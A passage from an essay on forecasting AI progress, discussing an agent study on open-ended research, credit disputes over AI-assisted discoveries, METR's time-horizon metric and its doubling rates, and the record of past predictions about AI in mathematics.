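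In mathematics, a computer can often check whether a machine has succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work without such a check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and these graders rejected both pieces of work. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

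Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The models were also weaker than the one behind the October manuscripts. Still, the result bears directly on step 3 of the risk argument, which requires machines that can do AI research and not only the programming for it. In its September post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities".

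Disputes over credit make the machines' contribution harder to judge. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If so, the group may have taken the most creative step, although Anthropic could still be right that Claude helped. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Experts told Scientific American that two of ten results OpenAI published in August drew on recent work without properly citing it.

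Human mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, and a proof can be new even if half the ideas in it are not. The disputes are a reason to discount claims that a machine worked alone, but they don't show that its discovery was just copying.

### How METR measures progress

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put progress in AI on a curve that forecasters can extend. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In outline,

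chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the model completes 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The longest tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time take a person only about 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon is therefore no promise that the model can do an afternoon's work reliably.

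METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

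The choice of doubling time matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A year later, the two rates in METR's table would give

12 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 206 hours, or 12 × 2^(365/196) ≈ 44 hours.

The first is about five working weeks and the second is little more than one.

METR can't currently tell which is closer. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR looks for the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours may fit the results almost equally well. Longer tasks would fix this, but someone would have to time skilled people doing them, which could mean weeks of paid work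 for each task.

### The record of forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, but a theorem as prominent as the unit-distance result did not come until 2026.

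Recent forecasts about mathematics have been more accurate. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, expected AI systems to work through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years" and to solve a few famous ones. OpenAI's release looks much like what he predicted, though it has hundreds of claimed solutions rather than thousands. When Epoch introduced a set of open problems in *FrontierMath*, it also correctly thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved.

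Sceptical judgements have quickly become outdated. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research questions basically right on the First Proof test. Howlett (2026) reported this as a poor grade in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The October manuscripts came out four months later. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, says in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026.

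Forecasts of AGI are harder to score, because the predicted dates haven't come yet. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But an expert can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about AGI, if the benchmarks leave out what is hardest.

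### From task scores to new ideas

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. Nobody knows how long it would take a person to prove one of the open conjectures on OpenAI's list, because no person has done it. METR's scale therefore can't measure discovery, however long the tasks become.

Scores on set problems were still informative about open ones. Over the fourteen months in which Tier 4 scores rose from 5 to 97.6 per cent, AI systems went from finding old papers on Erdős problems to proving new results. Brooks's warning about exponentials concerns how long such a trend will last, and is no reason to ignore the trend while it continues. The link between scores and new results is strongest where a computer can check the answer. The research that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no automatic check, and there skill at engineering did not bring success with the research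 question.

Researchers have no comparable series of scores to extend for explanation or the choice of problems. They could start one, for example by counting how often mathematicians reuse an idea from a machine's proof, or by asking models to rank open problems and checking years later which ones led to new work. Until then, rising scores for solving problems are only indirect evidence about the abilities Deutsch has in mind, and the value of that evidence depends on how closely those abilities are connected to solving problems.

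Deutsch thinks trends are hardly connected to whether machines can create new knowledge, and he would call any date for AGI a prophecy. But if the ability to create explanations has no intermediate levels, as he believes, measurements would show no progress towards it until somebody wrote the right program. The lack of visible progress today would then be no evidence that AGI is far away.
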